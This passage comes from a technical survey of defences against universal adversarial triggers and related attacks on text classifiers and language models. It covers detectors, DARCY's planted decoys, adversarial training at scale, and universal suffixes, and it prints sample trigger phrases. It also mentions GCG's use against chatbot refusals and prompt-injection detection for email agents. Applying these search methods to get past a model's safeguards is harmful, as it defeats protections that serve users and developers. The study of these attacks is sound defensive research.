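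Researchers would have to vary both the data and the model in one experiment to estimate how much each contributes to the weakness. They could train an LSTM and a BERT classifier on SST alone, on SST with extra ordinary reviews, and on SST with the same number of triggered copies, then search for new triggers against all six classifiers. If the ordinary reviews helped as much as the triggered copies, the original classifier had mainly lacked data. If only the triggered copies helped, it had lacked examples of irrelevant or hostile openings, which ordinary film reviews seldom provide. If BERT trained on SST alone outperformed the retrained LSTM, replacing the network would be more effective than retraining it.

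## A detector trained on the model's own triggers

Instead of retraining the classifier on a collection of triggers, a developer can use them to train a second network, a detector, to flag reviews that contain a trigger. Le, Park and Lee include such a detector, which they call Self Attack, in their study of DARCY, which first appeared under the title *Detecting Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attack with Honeypot* (2020). They used it only as a baseline for their own defence, but it is relevant to retraining because it tests whether a network trained on some triggers can detect others from the same search.

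### What a detector shares with retraining

For Self Attack, Le and colleagues run the trigger search several times against their own classifier, then train a detector to distinguish texts containing these triggers from ordinary ones. The developer can discard a flagged review or ask a person to read it, but the detector does not supply the correct label.

A detector avoids the problem of triggers that are opinions, because it only has to identify that someone probably added the phrase, whatever the correct label is. It can also use clues unrelated to the label, such as three adjectives in a row with no noun. However, it must not flag honest reviews, including those that open with a blunt verdict.

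If a detector recognises new triggers, they must share learnable features with the old ones. Retraining a classifier on a list of triggers relies on similar shared features, unless the classifier learns something broader, such as giving less weight to the opening words. But a good detector would not prove that a retrained classifier could label attacked reviews correctly, because the classifier must also identify the sentiment of the rest of the review without the trigger changing the result.

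Detection is also easier because it leaves the classifier unchanged. After retraining, an attacker who searches again may find quite different triggers. With Self Attack, the developer and the attacker search the same classifier, so their triggers should be more alike. If a detector still fails, that suggests retraining on a similar list would also do poorly.

### An attacker who skips the strongest words

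Two people who run the same search on the same classifier may well find the same phrase, so Le and colleagues also tested an attacker who deliberately looks for different ones. At each step, the search ranks possible replacement words by how much they should help the attack. This attacker skips the top 20 and chooses from further down the list. The resulting triggers are new to the detector, though they come from the same method. The toy classifier's attacker was in a similar position after retraining had removed the three strongest words.

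On SST, the recurrent network's detector caught only 35.9% of these attacks, while BERT's caught 82.5%. Le and colleagues also tested the detectors on Movie Reviews, a similar collection of film reviews, where they caught 85.1% and 95.2% respectively.

These percentages are true positive rates, the share of attacked texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. A detector that flagged every text would have a perfect true positive rate but be useless, so researchers also report the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve shows how the true positive rate rises with the false positive rate as the detector flags more texts. The area under it equals the probability that the detector rates a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%. On SST, Self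 Attack had an AUC of 66.1% with the recurrent network and 91.1% with BERT.

If a detector gives only a yes or a no, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area is simply

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{2}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The figures that Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, give for detectors of the same family fit this formula. If Le and colleagues calculated their AUC in the same way, the SST detector for the recurrent network flagged about 3.7% of clean texts, and the one for BERT flagged about 0.3%. The recurrent network's detector therefore did badly because it missed attacks, and its false alarms were fairly rare.

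Le and colleagues suggest, in discussing the ordinary attack, that SST contains many artifacts and that running the attack on a classifier does not uncover them all. Each artifact gives the attacker another set of useful words, and a detector trained on only some of those words may miss the rest. Retraining a classifier on a short list of triggers would have the same limitation.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. SST and Movie Reviews both come from a collection of Rotten Tomatoes sentences that Pang and Lee published in 2005, so they should share many artifacts. Yet the recurrent network's detector caught more than twice as many attacks on Movie Reviews. BERT's detector also did well on SST. BERT may help because its training on a large amount of general text taught it that "lifeless" and "soulless" are similar, which would let a detector that has seen one word recognise the other.

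Chance may also have affected the result. All the reviews in one attack begin with the same phrase, so a detector will flag most of them or miss most of them, depending on whether it recognises the phrase. An average over a few triggers can therefore be far from the average over many, even if each trigger appears in hundreds of reviews. The 35.9% might mean that the detector recognised about one trigger in three.

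A developer could test the coverage explanation by training detectors on the triggers from 1, 10 and 100 searches. If detection kept improving, Self Attack was trained on too few triggers. Arockiaraj and colleagues' 100 rounds don't settle this because their classifier changed between searches.

### Decoys that attract the search

Le and colleagues designed DARCY to avoid having to find every trigger. It plants weaknesses in the classifier that an attacker's search is likely to find first. Security specialists call this kind of bait a honeypot. The idea had already worked on image classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which calls the planted weaknesses trapdoors.

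Suppose the developer wants to catch triggers that make negative reviews look positive. DARCY selects a few decoy words for the label "positive", puts them in front of negative training reviews, and gives those copies the wrong label on purpose. It trains the classifier on these copies together with the ordinary reviews. For a decoy $s_c$ that points to label $c$, the training roughly minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} l(w,x,y)\;+\;\gamma\sum_{(x,y):\,y\neq c} l(w,[s_c;x],c)$$

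where $l(w,x,y)$ is the loss for giving text $x$ the label $y$, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the decoys get. The first sum keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary reviews. The second teaches it to answer $c$ whenever the decoy is present. Adversarial training does the reverse, since it keeps the true label.

The trigger search follows the new classifier's gradients, which point towards the decoys and words that act like them. A separate detector learns to recognise how the classifier responds to the decoys, so it can flag a trigger it has never seen if that trigger produces a similar response.

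The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught when the attacker skipped the 20 strongest candidates. DARCY used five decoys for each label.

| Reviews and network | Self Attack | DARCY |
|---|---|---|
| SST, recurrent | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| SST, BERT | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| Movie Reviews, recurrent | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| Movie Reviews, BERT | 95.2% | 85.3% |

DARCY's results vary much less, presumably because the developer has some control over what the attacker finds. DARCY does much better than Self Attack for the recurrent network on SST but worse for BERT on Movie Reviews, so Self Attack is not always the weaker method, although it is less dependable. Both do worse with a convolutional network on SST, catching 23.8% and 71.5% of attacks.

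Using several decoys makes it harder for the attacker to avoid them all. But each one teaches the classifier another false rule, which could lower its accuracy on clean texts. Le and colleagues report a small drop of roughly one to two points in F1. Large numbers of decoys do more harm. When Peng and colleagues planted 50 in a convolutional network, its accuracy fell by about 35%.

DARCY also leaves the classifier itself unprotected, so the defence depends entirely on the detector. When Peng and colleagues used ordinary triggers on SST against recurrent and convolutional classifiers defended by DARCY, the classifiers labelled fewer than 1% of the attacked texts correctly. They also found triggers that the detector largely missed on convolutional networks.

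Detection and retraining can be roughly compared by estimating the share of attacked reviews that end up with correct labels. The estimate for detection assumes that a person reads every flagged review and labels it correctly, and that the classifier gets 3% of the remaining attacked reviews right, as the film-review classifier did before retraining. A detector that catches 35.9% of attacks would then give correct labels for about 38% of attacked reviews, and one that catches 89.4% would do so for about 90%. The best retrained classifier of Arockiaraj and colleagues reached 48.8%. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and attacks were different, and it leaves out the cost of paying someone to read the flagged reviews, which retraining avoids.

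### Detectors that learn no triggers

Some newer methods need no example triggers, so they avoid the problem of finding enough of them. *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that looks for words with an unusually large effect on an existing classifier. It leaves out one word at a time, runs the classifier on the rest, and calculates a loss value for the missing word. It flags the text if the highest and lowest values are too far apart.

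In one example, the attacker added "ransacked sorriest garbage" to a favourable review. Of the words Chen and colleagues print from that review, these three had the lowest values, between 1.9 and 3.7, while "lovely" had 5.0. The values can therefore sometimes show where the trigger is. Chen and colleagues hope to use them to remove triggers and recover the original texts, so detection could then be used to correct labels.

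The method's weakness is false alarms. On SST, it caught 99.5% of attacks on a recurrent classifier but also flagged 28.6% of clean reviews. It flagged only 6.8% of clean news articles. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to length, since a single word can strongly influence the prediction in a short text. They report that an extra rule for short texts cut false alarms by about half.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, instead use the classifier's training history. The developer saves a copy of the classifier after each pass through the training data. When a review arrives, every copy classifies it, and the method measures how far each earlier copy's answer is from the final copy's. Attacked and clean texts tend to produce different patterns of disagreement. To make the difference clearer, the method compresses the pattern and breaks it down into frequencies,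 as with a sound recording. Another model, trained only on clean texts, then flags anything too unusual.

Gao and colleagues tested this with BERT on SST, using ten passes of training and four attacks, one of them the universal trigger attack. The detector caught more than 97% of the texts from each attack at a 1% false positive rate, and more than 98.6% at 3%. The other three attacks alter the words of the text itself, and DARCY detects such changes little better than chance.

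The next table compares the newer detectors with DARCY on SST, using ordinary triggers without the rule that skips the strongest words. The DARCY figures come from Peng and colleagues' tests with five decoys. The last column applies the false positive rates to a hypothetical batch of 10,000 reviews, 100 of which contain a trigger.

| Detector | Network | Attacks caught | Clean texts flagged | False alarms in the batch |
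|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARCY | Recurrent | 94.3% | 29.0% | 2,871 |
| Chen and colleagues | Recurrent | 99.5% | 28.6% | 2,831 |
| DARCY | BERT | 89.4% | 1.6% | 158 |
| Gao and colleagues | BERT | Over 97% | 1% | 99 |

Even at a false positive rate of 1%, about half of the flagged reviews would be clean, because clean reviews are far more common than attacked ones. At 29%, someone would have to read nearly 3,000 clean reviews to find about a hundred attacked ones. Chen and colleagues list a much lower false positive rate for DARCY on SST, 3.2%, but their DARCY figures match those of Le and colleagues for the attacker who skips the strongest words, so their comparison mixes two different attacks. It is unclear why Peng and colleagues got so many more false positives with the recurrent network.

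The 2025 detector has the best results in the table, but its tests may have been favourable. Gao and colleagues fit it to clean examples that the classifier labels correctly, so honest reviews that are hard to classify may cause more false alarms than the setting suggests. They also report good results against an attacker who has all the saved copies and tries to imitate the pattern of a clean input. But they cap the size of the change this attacker can make, and that cap has no close equivalent for triggers. A trigger search that penalised unusual patterns would be a more relevant test for film reviews.

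Two detectors from 2026 are harder to compare. The detector in Tuck and Verma's *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2026) combines the importance of each word with the stability of the text's embedding. They report that it works on new datasets, attacks and models without retraining, but the detection results in their abstract are for word-level attacks and include no mention of universal triggers.

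*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) is closer in design to Self Attack, although it deals with hidden instructions in emails that an AI agent might read and obey. Its detector was trained on generated attacks that combine parts from five lists, and the test attacks used only parts that were absent from training. The detector caught 88.0% of the test attacks and flagged 4.7% of clean emails. These results are better than Self Attack's on SST with a recurrent network, but all the attacks followed the same five-part plan, which gave the detector a regular structure to learn. A trigger search has no such plan and can return any words that change the classifier's answer.

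## Larger models, stronger attacks and a phrase in a new place

Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained one small network on phrases that always came at the start of the review. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues retrained language models of many sizes on attacked texts, including film reviews, and then changed the attack by running the search for longer, switching to a different search, or moving the phrase to another place in the text. An early version, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), used smaller models and reached a different conclusion on one important point.

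Their phrases are not universal triggers, because the attack fits a new phrase to each text, and a phrase that flips one review may not flip the next. Their good results are therefore more informative about universal triggers than their bad ones. A classifier that withstands every fitted phrase of a given length and position also withstands every universal one, by the ordering that Mummadi and colleagues proved for images. But a classifier that fails against fitted phrases may still resist universal ones, which are harder to find.

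Even the good results call for some caution. The tests use at most 128 attack steps on each text, but a universal search can run far more because it only has to find one phrase.

The training also differs from retraining on a short list of triggers because every attacked text has its own phrase. After five rounds the classifier has had about 1,000 phrases to learn from, so memorising a few would not help much.

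### The models and the three attacks

The Pythia models are a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same way, with sizes from about 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Howe and colleagues turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of the task. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

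Sentiment was one of six classification tasks. It used IMDB film reviews of up to 1,000 tokens, far longer than the single sentences in SST, and every model labelled more than 85% of the clean reviews correctly. Another task was to recognise spam emails, and a harder one, called Harmless, was to decide in which of two conversations an AI assistant had behaved more harmlessly. The film-review results come from the Pythia models, and most of the detailed results on new attacks come from the spam task.

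The main attack is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which other researchers developed in 2023 to make chatbots answer forbidden requests. It works much like the Wallace search, but on one text at a time. It starts by adding ten arbitrary tokens to the end of the text. Each iteration then uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for each token, tries 128 single-token swaps and keeps the best one.

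The random-token attack uses no gradients. It keeps filling the ten places with new random tokens until the label flips or it reaches a limit, usually 1,280 tries. BEAST, the third attack, builds a 25-token phrase one token at a time. A small language model proposes the next token, and the attack keeps the seven most promising partial phrases at each step. Because the tokens come from a language model, they are hard to catch with a filter for improbable text. In a check on 21 spam and Harmless texts, BEAST raised the peak improbability of only two.

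Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand to make sure the correct labels had not changed. One attack phrase they print, from the middle of a glowing review of *Mr. Bean*, contains both "badly" and "masterpiece". A stray "badly" is unlikely to change how a reader would label a review of a few hundred words, so opinion words are less of a problem here than in SST's one-sentence reviews.

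### Retraining on a growing pool

Each round begins with an attack on 200 training texts, using the current classifier. The attacked texts go into a pool with their correct labels, and the classifier then trains on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. In the first round, 200 of the 1,000 are attacked texts, and this number rises by 200 each round to a maximum of 800.

From the fifth round on, the pool holds more texts than the classifier can use in one round. Howe and colleagues rank the attacked texts by how recent they are and how high the classifier's loss on them is, then average the two ranks. A text 140 places higher in the combined ranking is twice as likely to enter the next round. Old attacks therefore stay in the mixture, as in the growing collection that Pérolat and colleagues used for images, but each round takes the same amount of compute.

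The attack also gets stronger during training, from 8 iterations of GCG at the start to 64 at the end, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops finding phrases that work. The largest models train for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, which evens out the amount of compute used.

On several tasks, five rounds of retraining cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Classifiers trained against GCG kept or improved their accuracy on clean texts. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues describe an attack that used a millionth as much computing as the Pythia models' original training. It succeeded half the time at first, and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of retraining.

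These scores come from testing the retrained classifier on phrases found by new searches against it, and on texts it had not trained on. The improvement is much larger than on SST, where fresh triggers still flipped at least 42% of the correct labels after 100 rounds. Here, the Pythia models had learned from a huge amount of general text, the training phrases were more varied, and ten tokens make up a small part of a long review. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

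In the early version, Howe and colleagues started from different saved copies of the same Pythia model, all from the last tenth of its original training, and also varied the random seed of the new last layer. Before retraining, these changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold difference in model size. The result of any experiment with a single seed, including the one on SST, may therefore partly reflect chance. Adversarial training made the relationship between size and robustness much more regular.

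Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more computing in total. In an example from the early version, a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million was after four. The smaller model had trained on 2,900 batches and the larger on 1,250. Multiplying parameters (in millions) by batches gives 51,040 for the smaller model and 55,875 for the larger, so the smaller one also took slightly less computing to train, excluding the computing used to find the attacks. Extra rounds bring diminishing returns, though, and the larger models in the early experiments ended up more robust.

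### Longer searches and different ones

The mildest change is to give the same attack more time. In the early experiments, classifiers were trained against 10 iterations of GCG and then tested against 30, which defeated undefended models almost every time. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a post on the project by Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), reports that after ten rounds of training, the longer attack succeeded about half the time against the smaller models and less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. These results are evidently for film reviews, since the post contrasts them with spam, where the attack succeeded less than 30% of the time even against the smaller models. The final version trained against up to 64 iterations and tested with 128, and the protection held at every model size.

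The protection also held against BEAST in tests on spam. BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG, so this is not a hard test. But BEAST doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so the protection can't come only from gradients that mislead the search.

Random phrases take much less computation to produce than optimised ones, so a developer might prefer to train on them. In the final version, this helped only a little. It lowered GCG's success against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained little. Howe and colleagues give these percentages without naming a task. They suspect that small models rely on simple cues and so can learn something from any odd-looking ending, while large models need harder examples to improve.

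The early version found nearly the opposite. Training on random phrases brought GCG's success rate below 25% within four rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters. For smaller models, it was still near 70% at best after ten rounds. In their post, Howe and colleagues report the same divide for film reviews and spam, and suggest that the larger models learned a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious.

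The two versions report similar results for small models but different results for large ones. The length of the attack probably explains much of the difference. The early version used 10 iterations of GCG, while the final one used up to 128 against models trained on random phrases. A large model that has learned to discount strange endings might withstand a short search but not a long one. The classifiers also differed in their initial training, which used 2,000 clean texts in the early version and 20,000 in the final one. The later result deserves more weight because its attack was stronger, so a developer who wants protection against optimised phrases should train on optimised phrases.

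### Moving the phrase

All the training phrases came at the end of the text. To test other positions, Howe and colleagues ran GCG with the ten tokens placed 90% of the way through the text, and then at the front. In a 300-word review, the 90% position leaves about 30 words after the phrase.

On spam, the large Pythia models kept most of their protection when the phrase moved to the 90% mark. Smaller ones improved more slowly during training, and some stopped improving. With the phrase at the front, no model reliably kept its protection. Howe and colleagues ran the same two tests on film reviews, and they describe the results for the other combinations of model and task as similar, without giving percentages.

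The model size needed to withstand the phrase seems to depend on the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, withstood it at the 90% mark on spam, but not on the harder Harmless task. If accuracy on clean texts is a guide, judging film reviews is closer to spam in difficulty, so a fairly small model may be enough to withstand the phrase in its new position.

These models probably fail when the phrase is at the front because they process text from left to right, so what they compute for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A phrase at the end can't change what the model has already computed about the review. It can interfere only with the last step, when the classifier uses the whole text to choose a label, and learning to discount the last few tokens may be enough to prevent that. A phrase at the front can affect the processing of every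 word that follows, and training on phrases at the end doesn't prepare the model for this.

The same property means that testing the phrase at the front takes more computation. The attacker can store the computations for the review and reuse them for each candidate phrase when the phrase is at the end, but must process the whole review again for each candidate when it is at the front. Howe and colleagues therefore ran this test with only one random seed. The failure on spam appeared across model sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to that seed, but small differences between models mean little.

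This failure shows that training on phrases at one position does not automatically protect a classifier against phrases at others, even when the model has billions of parameters and trains on hundreds of different phrases. Like other failures against fitted phrases, it may not apply fully to universal triggers. It also doesn't show what happens when a classifier trains on phrases at the front and is attacked with one at the end. The obvious remedy is to vary the positions of the training phrases, which worked for Wang and Bansal in question answering, but Howe and colleagues did not try it.

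### What each side has to spend

Because a longer search always finds more, a success rate means little without the effort behind it. For GCG and the random-token attack, Howe and colleagues fitted the relation

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the computing the attacker spends, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and task. The fraction on the left is the odds of success. If $a$ were 0.5, four times the computing would double the odds, taking a success rate of 2% to about 4%. On film reviews, $a$ generally got smaller as the undefended Pythia models got larger, so extra effort brought the attacker less. On the task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made little difference against GCG.

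For the retrained models, Howe and colleagues asked how much an attacker must spend on one text to succeed 2% of the time, and how that cost rises as the developer spends more on adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the result is close to a straight line for each model, which corresponds to

$$A\approx c\,D^{\,s}$$

with $A$ for the attacker's computing, $D$ for the developer's, $s$ for the slope of the line and $c$ for a constant. The slope was below 1 for every model size. When the developer doubles the computing, the attacker can therefore keep the same success rate with less than a doubling. With an invented slope of 0.5, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much, and if the developer spent 100 times as much, the attacker would need 10 times as much.

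The main plot of this relation is for spam, and an appendix has one for film reviews. The slopes are even less favourable to the developer when the attack is of a new kind or the phrase is in a new position. But larger models shift the whole line in the developer's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacks will eventually need more compute than defence, though this extrapolates well beyond their largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

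The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. The developer runs adversarial training once, while an attacker who fits a phrase to each text has to run a new search every time. With a universal trigger, the attacker also needs only one search. If that search takes 1,000 times as much compute as a search on one review, an attacker who pastes the phrase into 100,000 reviews uses a hundredth as much compute per review as one who fits a phrase to each. The universal phrase will flip fewer reviews than fitted phrases would, but it may still be the more efficient way to attack reviews in bulk. The compute figures of Howe and colleagues therefore probably make the developer's position look better than it would be against universal triggers.

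### Universal phrases against recent language models

Two papers from December 2025 tested universal phrases on language models that act as sentiment classifiers without training for the task. The model receives a review followed by "The answer is:", and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to words that stand for each label. The phrase, here called a suffix, goes between the review and "The answer is:".

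Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, found a way around the problem that an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. They give every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the suffix, and feed the model a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings:

$$\delta_k=\sum_{v}P_{k,v}\,e_v$$

Here $P_{k,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $k$, and $e_v$ is its embedding. A small change in the probabilities changes the loss only slightly, so the search can proceed in small steps, as it can with an image. Random noise keeps the search from converging too early. At the end, the most probable tokens at each position form the suffix. One four-token suffix was "dash OleDb dangling haste".

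They optimised each suffix on Qwen2-1.5B for five tasks at once, then tested it on two other models of similar size. The table gives accuracy on SST, calculated from the clean scores and the reported drops. In half the tests, the prompt also contained four worked examples.

| Model | Worked examples | No suffix | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 91% | 74% | 75% | 79% |
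| Qwen2-1.5B | Four | 76% | 46% | 48% | 63% |
| Phi-1.5 | None | 71% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Phi-1.5 | Four | 73% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| TinyLlama | None | 45% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| TinyLlama | Four | 86% | 79% | 79% | 82% |

Soor and colleagues conclude that worked examples partly protect a model. But on film reviews, Qwen2 lost more points to the four-token suffix with examples (30) than without them (17).

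The drops are smaller than the 57 points that "zoning tapping fiennes" took from an LSTM, but that figure covers only positive reviews, while these scores cover both labels. A suffix that made a model answer "negative" every time would still leave an average of around 50%, and several scores in the table are already at or below that level. Without worked examples, Phi-1.5 lost the same number of points at all three lengths, which suggests that each suffix made it give nearly every review the same label. A pair of suffixes, one for each label, could lower accuracy much further.

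The samples were also small. Each accuracy drop without worked examples is a multiple of 1/128, so the test apparently used 128 reviews. Qwen2's 17-point loss would then mean 22 fewer reviews classified correctly.

The second paper, *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025), describes a trial-and-error search that samples suffixes, measures how much each one harms performance, and makes the tokens in the more harmful ones more likely to be sampled again. On SST, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 89% to 75% with a four-token suffix and to 68% with a ten-token suffix.

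Both papers also used a version of the Wallace search to find four-token triggers for Qwen2. Without worked examples in the prompt, these lowered accuracy on SST by 7 points in one paper and not at all in the other. This is weak evidence that newer models resist such triggers, because the search had to find one phrase for five tasks and all their labels, whereas Wallace and colleagues targeted one label of one dataset. The suffix that had no effect on Qwen2 also lowered TinyLlama's accuracy by 22 points when the prompt contained worked examples, three times as much as the new method's suffix.

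Both papers kept the weights fixed, so neither tested retraining on its suffixes. Howe and colleagues did retrain their models, but on phrases fitted to single texts. No published study appears to have retrained a language model of this kind on universal phrases for sentiment and then searched for new phrases.

In such an experiment, the weighted-average search of Soor and colleagues would let a developer adjust a shared trigger slightly after every batch, as Shafahi and colleagues did with images, instead of alternating between full searches and long periods of retraining. The trial-and-error search needs only the model's output probabilities, so it could test whether retraining had made the classifier harder to fool or had only made its gradients misleading.

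## Training on one kind of attack and meeting another

A trigger adds words to a review, while many other attacks only change the words already there. If retraining on triggers protects a classifier only against added phrases, an attacker can get around it by changing the review's existing words instead.

Most of the experiments use three word-changing attacks, which *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) defines. TextFooler ranks the words in a text by importance and replaces the important ones with words of similar meaning and grammar, so "it's hard to imagine" might become "it's challenging to imagine". PWWS also replaces words, choosing them by how much they matter to the classifier and how far a replacement would shift its probabilities. TextBugger changes single characters as well as whole words. All three fit their changes to each text, so none is universal.

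### From triggers to changed words

The direct evidence on film reviews concerns detection rather than retraining. Peng and colleagues ran the three attacks against DARCY, the detector that learns from planted trigger phrases. DARCY's AUC was 49.9% or 50.0% on both Movie Reviews and SST with all three networks they tried, no better than guessing. On ordinary triggers, it was between 82.6% and 96.4%.

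The detectors flagged attacked texts almost exactly as often as clean ones. On SST with TextFooler, they flagged 53.9% of both with the recurrent network and 99.4% of both with BERT. These rates are odd, because the share of clean texts flagged shouldn't depend on the attack, and BERT's detector flagged only 1.6% of clean texts in the trigger test. Peng and colleagues may have used a different threshold or different clean texts. The chance-level result is still believable, because changing "hard" to "challenging" doesn't add anything like DARCY's decoy words.

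A retrained classifier could do better than a detector because it might learn to rely less on any single word. But Arockiaraj and colleagues report testing theirs only on triggers, and there seems to be no published test of a trigger-trained sentiment classifier against word substitution. Running TextFooler on the classifier before and after retraining would be a simple test. If the classifier had only learned to discount opening words, its accuracy under TextFooler should hardly change.

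Outside sentiment classification, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested both directions. One of their models was a reranker, which orders search results by how well each passage answers a query. In one attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and counted the attack as successful if the passage's score rose. In another, they used gradients to swap tokens in an irrelevant passage until the passage ranked first or they reached 512 steps.

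| Reranker's training | Inserted sentences that succeeded | Token-swap attacks that succeeded | Average steps per token-swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 21.1% | 97.9% | 62 |
| Inserted text | 0.2% | 100% | 52 |
| Token swaps | 21.8% | 88.3% | 178 |
| Four methods combined | 0.3% | 94.5% | 151 |

Training on inserted text nearly eliminated successful insertion attacks, even though the test used new sentences, but it made token-swap attacks slightly easier. Training on token swaps made swap attacks take almost three times as many steps but gave no protection against insertions.

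Protection carried over somewhat better in a reward model, which grades chatbot answers. Training it on inserted sentences raised the average length of a token-swap attack from 94 to 142 steps. The reward model was about five times as large as the reranker, so either its size or its task could explain the difference. The inserted sentences were ordinary, unoptimised text, so these results are only a rough guide to triggers.

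*Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes a similar limit in a model that chooses from a list of options. Fine-tuning on one type of inserted sentence lowered the success of unseen types by 29 to 30 points, but lowered the success of an attack using unusual Unicode characters by only one or two points. These reductions are relative to a control model fine-tuned on extra copies of existing texts, so further training alone doesn't explain them. Fine-tuning on a different attack made one unseen attack succeed 6.2 points more often.

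### From shifted word embeddings to triggers

Some adversarial training shifts the word embeddings rather than changing the text, much as adversarial training on images shifts pixels. Each text gets its own shift, up to a set size. The shifted embeddings usually fall between those of real words, so the classifier learns to give the same answer throughout a small region around each embedding. PGD (projected gradient descent) finds the shift in several small steps and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the limit. FreeAT and FreeLB save time by also using those gradient computations to update the weights.

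Peng and colleagues trained classifiers with each of these methods and attacked them with universal triggers. The two tasks were separating subjective sentences from objective ones and sorting news articles by topic, neither of which is sentiment classification. The results for these defences leave out the two film-review datasets. The table shows accuracy.

| Task and network | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, PGD | Attacked, FreeAT | Attacked, FreeLB |
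|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, recurrent | 89.1% | 7.7% | 61.5% | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Subjectivity, convolutional | 87.4% | 12.1% | 35.7% | 48.0% | 29.5% |
| Subjectivity, BERT | 94.4% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| News, recurrent | 85.6% | 52.6% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| News, convolutional | 84.3% | 26.2% | 59.6% | 54.2% | 42.5% |
| News, BERT | 88.7% | 32.9% | 44.6% | 58.5% | 19.4% |

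On the subjectivity task, the recurrent network regained 59% to 72% of the accuracy it had lost, without training on any triggers. That is at least as large a share as the film-review classifier regained after 100 rounds of retraining on triggers, though the tasks and attacks differ. Accuracy on unattacked text fell in only one of the 18 defended classifiers, by 1.2 points.

BERT gained much less. On subjectivity, all three methods lowered its accuracy under attack by five or six points. On news, FreeAT raised it by about 26 points and FreeLB lowered it by 13.5, although the two methods are closely related. FreeLB was the best of the three for the recurrent network on both tasks, so a developer could not have predicted BERT's result from another network's.

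The large gains may be partly an effect of the test. Peng and colleagues do not say in the main text whether they searched for new triggers against each defended classifier. If they reused triggers found on the undefended classifiers, some of the recovery would have come from testing those triggers on a different model. Three of the six starting accuracies (7.7%, 12.1% and 52.6%) also match the paper's figures for classifiers protected by DARCY. If the starting classifiers contained DARCY's decoys, which are deliberate weaknesses, removing them would account for part of the improvement.

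Training on small shifts won't necessarily help against triggers. A trigger leaves the review's embeddings unchanged and puts new ones in front of them, which can be as extreme as the vocabulary allows. So the rule for images, that resistance to perturbations made separately for each image brings resistance to universal ones, doesn't carry over. Any benefit must be indirect. A classifier whose answer changes little when an embedding moves may react less sharply to any one word, including a trigger word. BERT may have had less to gain from this because its training on general text had already taught it how words relate.

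Tamber and colleagues also tried PGD with a single step per text. It lowered the success rate of inserted sentences against the reranker only slightly, from 21.1% to 20.1%.

### From one word swap to another

There is more evidence on sentiment when both attacks change words. The early studies mostly tested a retrained model on the attack it had trained on. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), for example, describes retraining models on film reviews altered by TextFooler, after which TextFooler had more difficulty fooling the models. Li, Zhang and colleagues go slightly further in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), their paper on CLARE, an attack that can replace, insert or merge words. They remark in a footnote that their retrained model was harder to fool with other attacks than with CLARE. They give no figures for this, and the model sorted news rather than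 reviews.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, tested whether training on one attack protects a model against others. They designed a fast attack that swaps important words for near-synonyms. Before each of three passes through the training data, they attacked about 20% of the training texts and added the altered texts that fooled the model to the clean ones. They then attacked the retrained models with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE (which fills gaps with words that BERT predicts from the context) and PSO (which takes its replacements from a dictionary of related meanings).

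The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after this training.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training attack | 42.9% to 12.7% | 25.4% to 11.5% | 20.9% to 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% to 66.0% | 55.9% to 57.9% | 91.6% to 90.6% |
| PWWS | 87.5% to 70.9% | 67.9% to 65.4% | 82.1% to 80.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% to 46.7% | 37.8% to 34.4% | 52.6% to 51.5% |
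| PSO | 43.8% to 16.5% | 40.3% to 26.4% | 81.6% to 73.2% |

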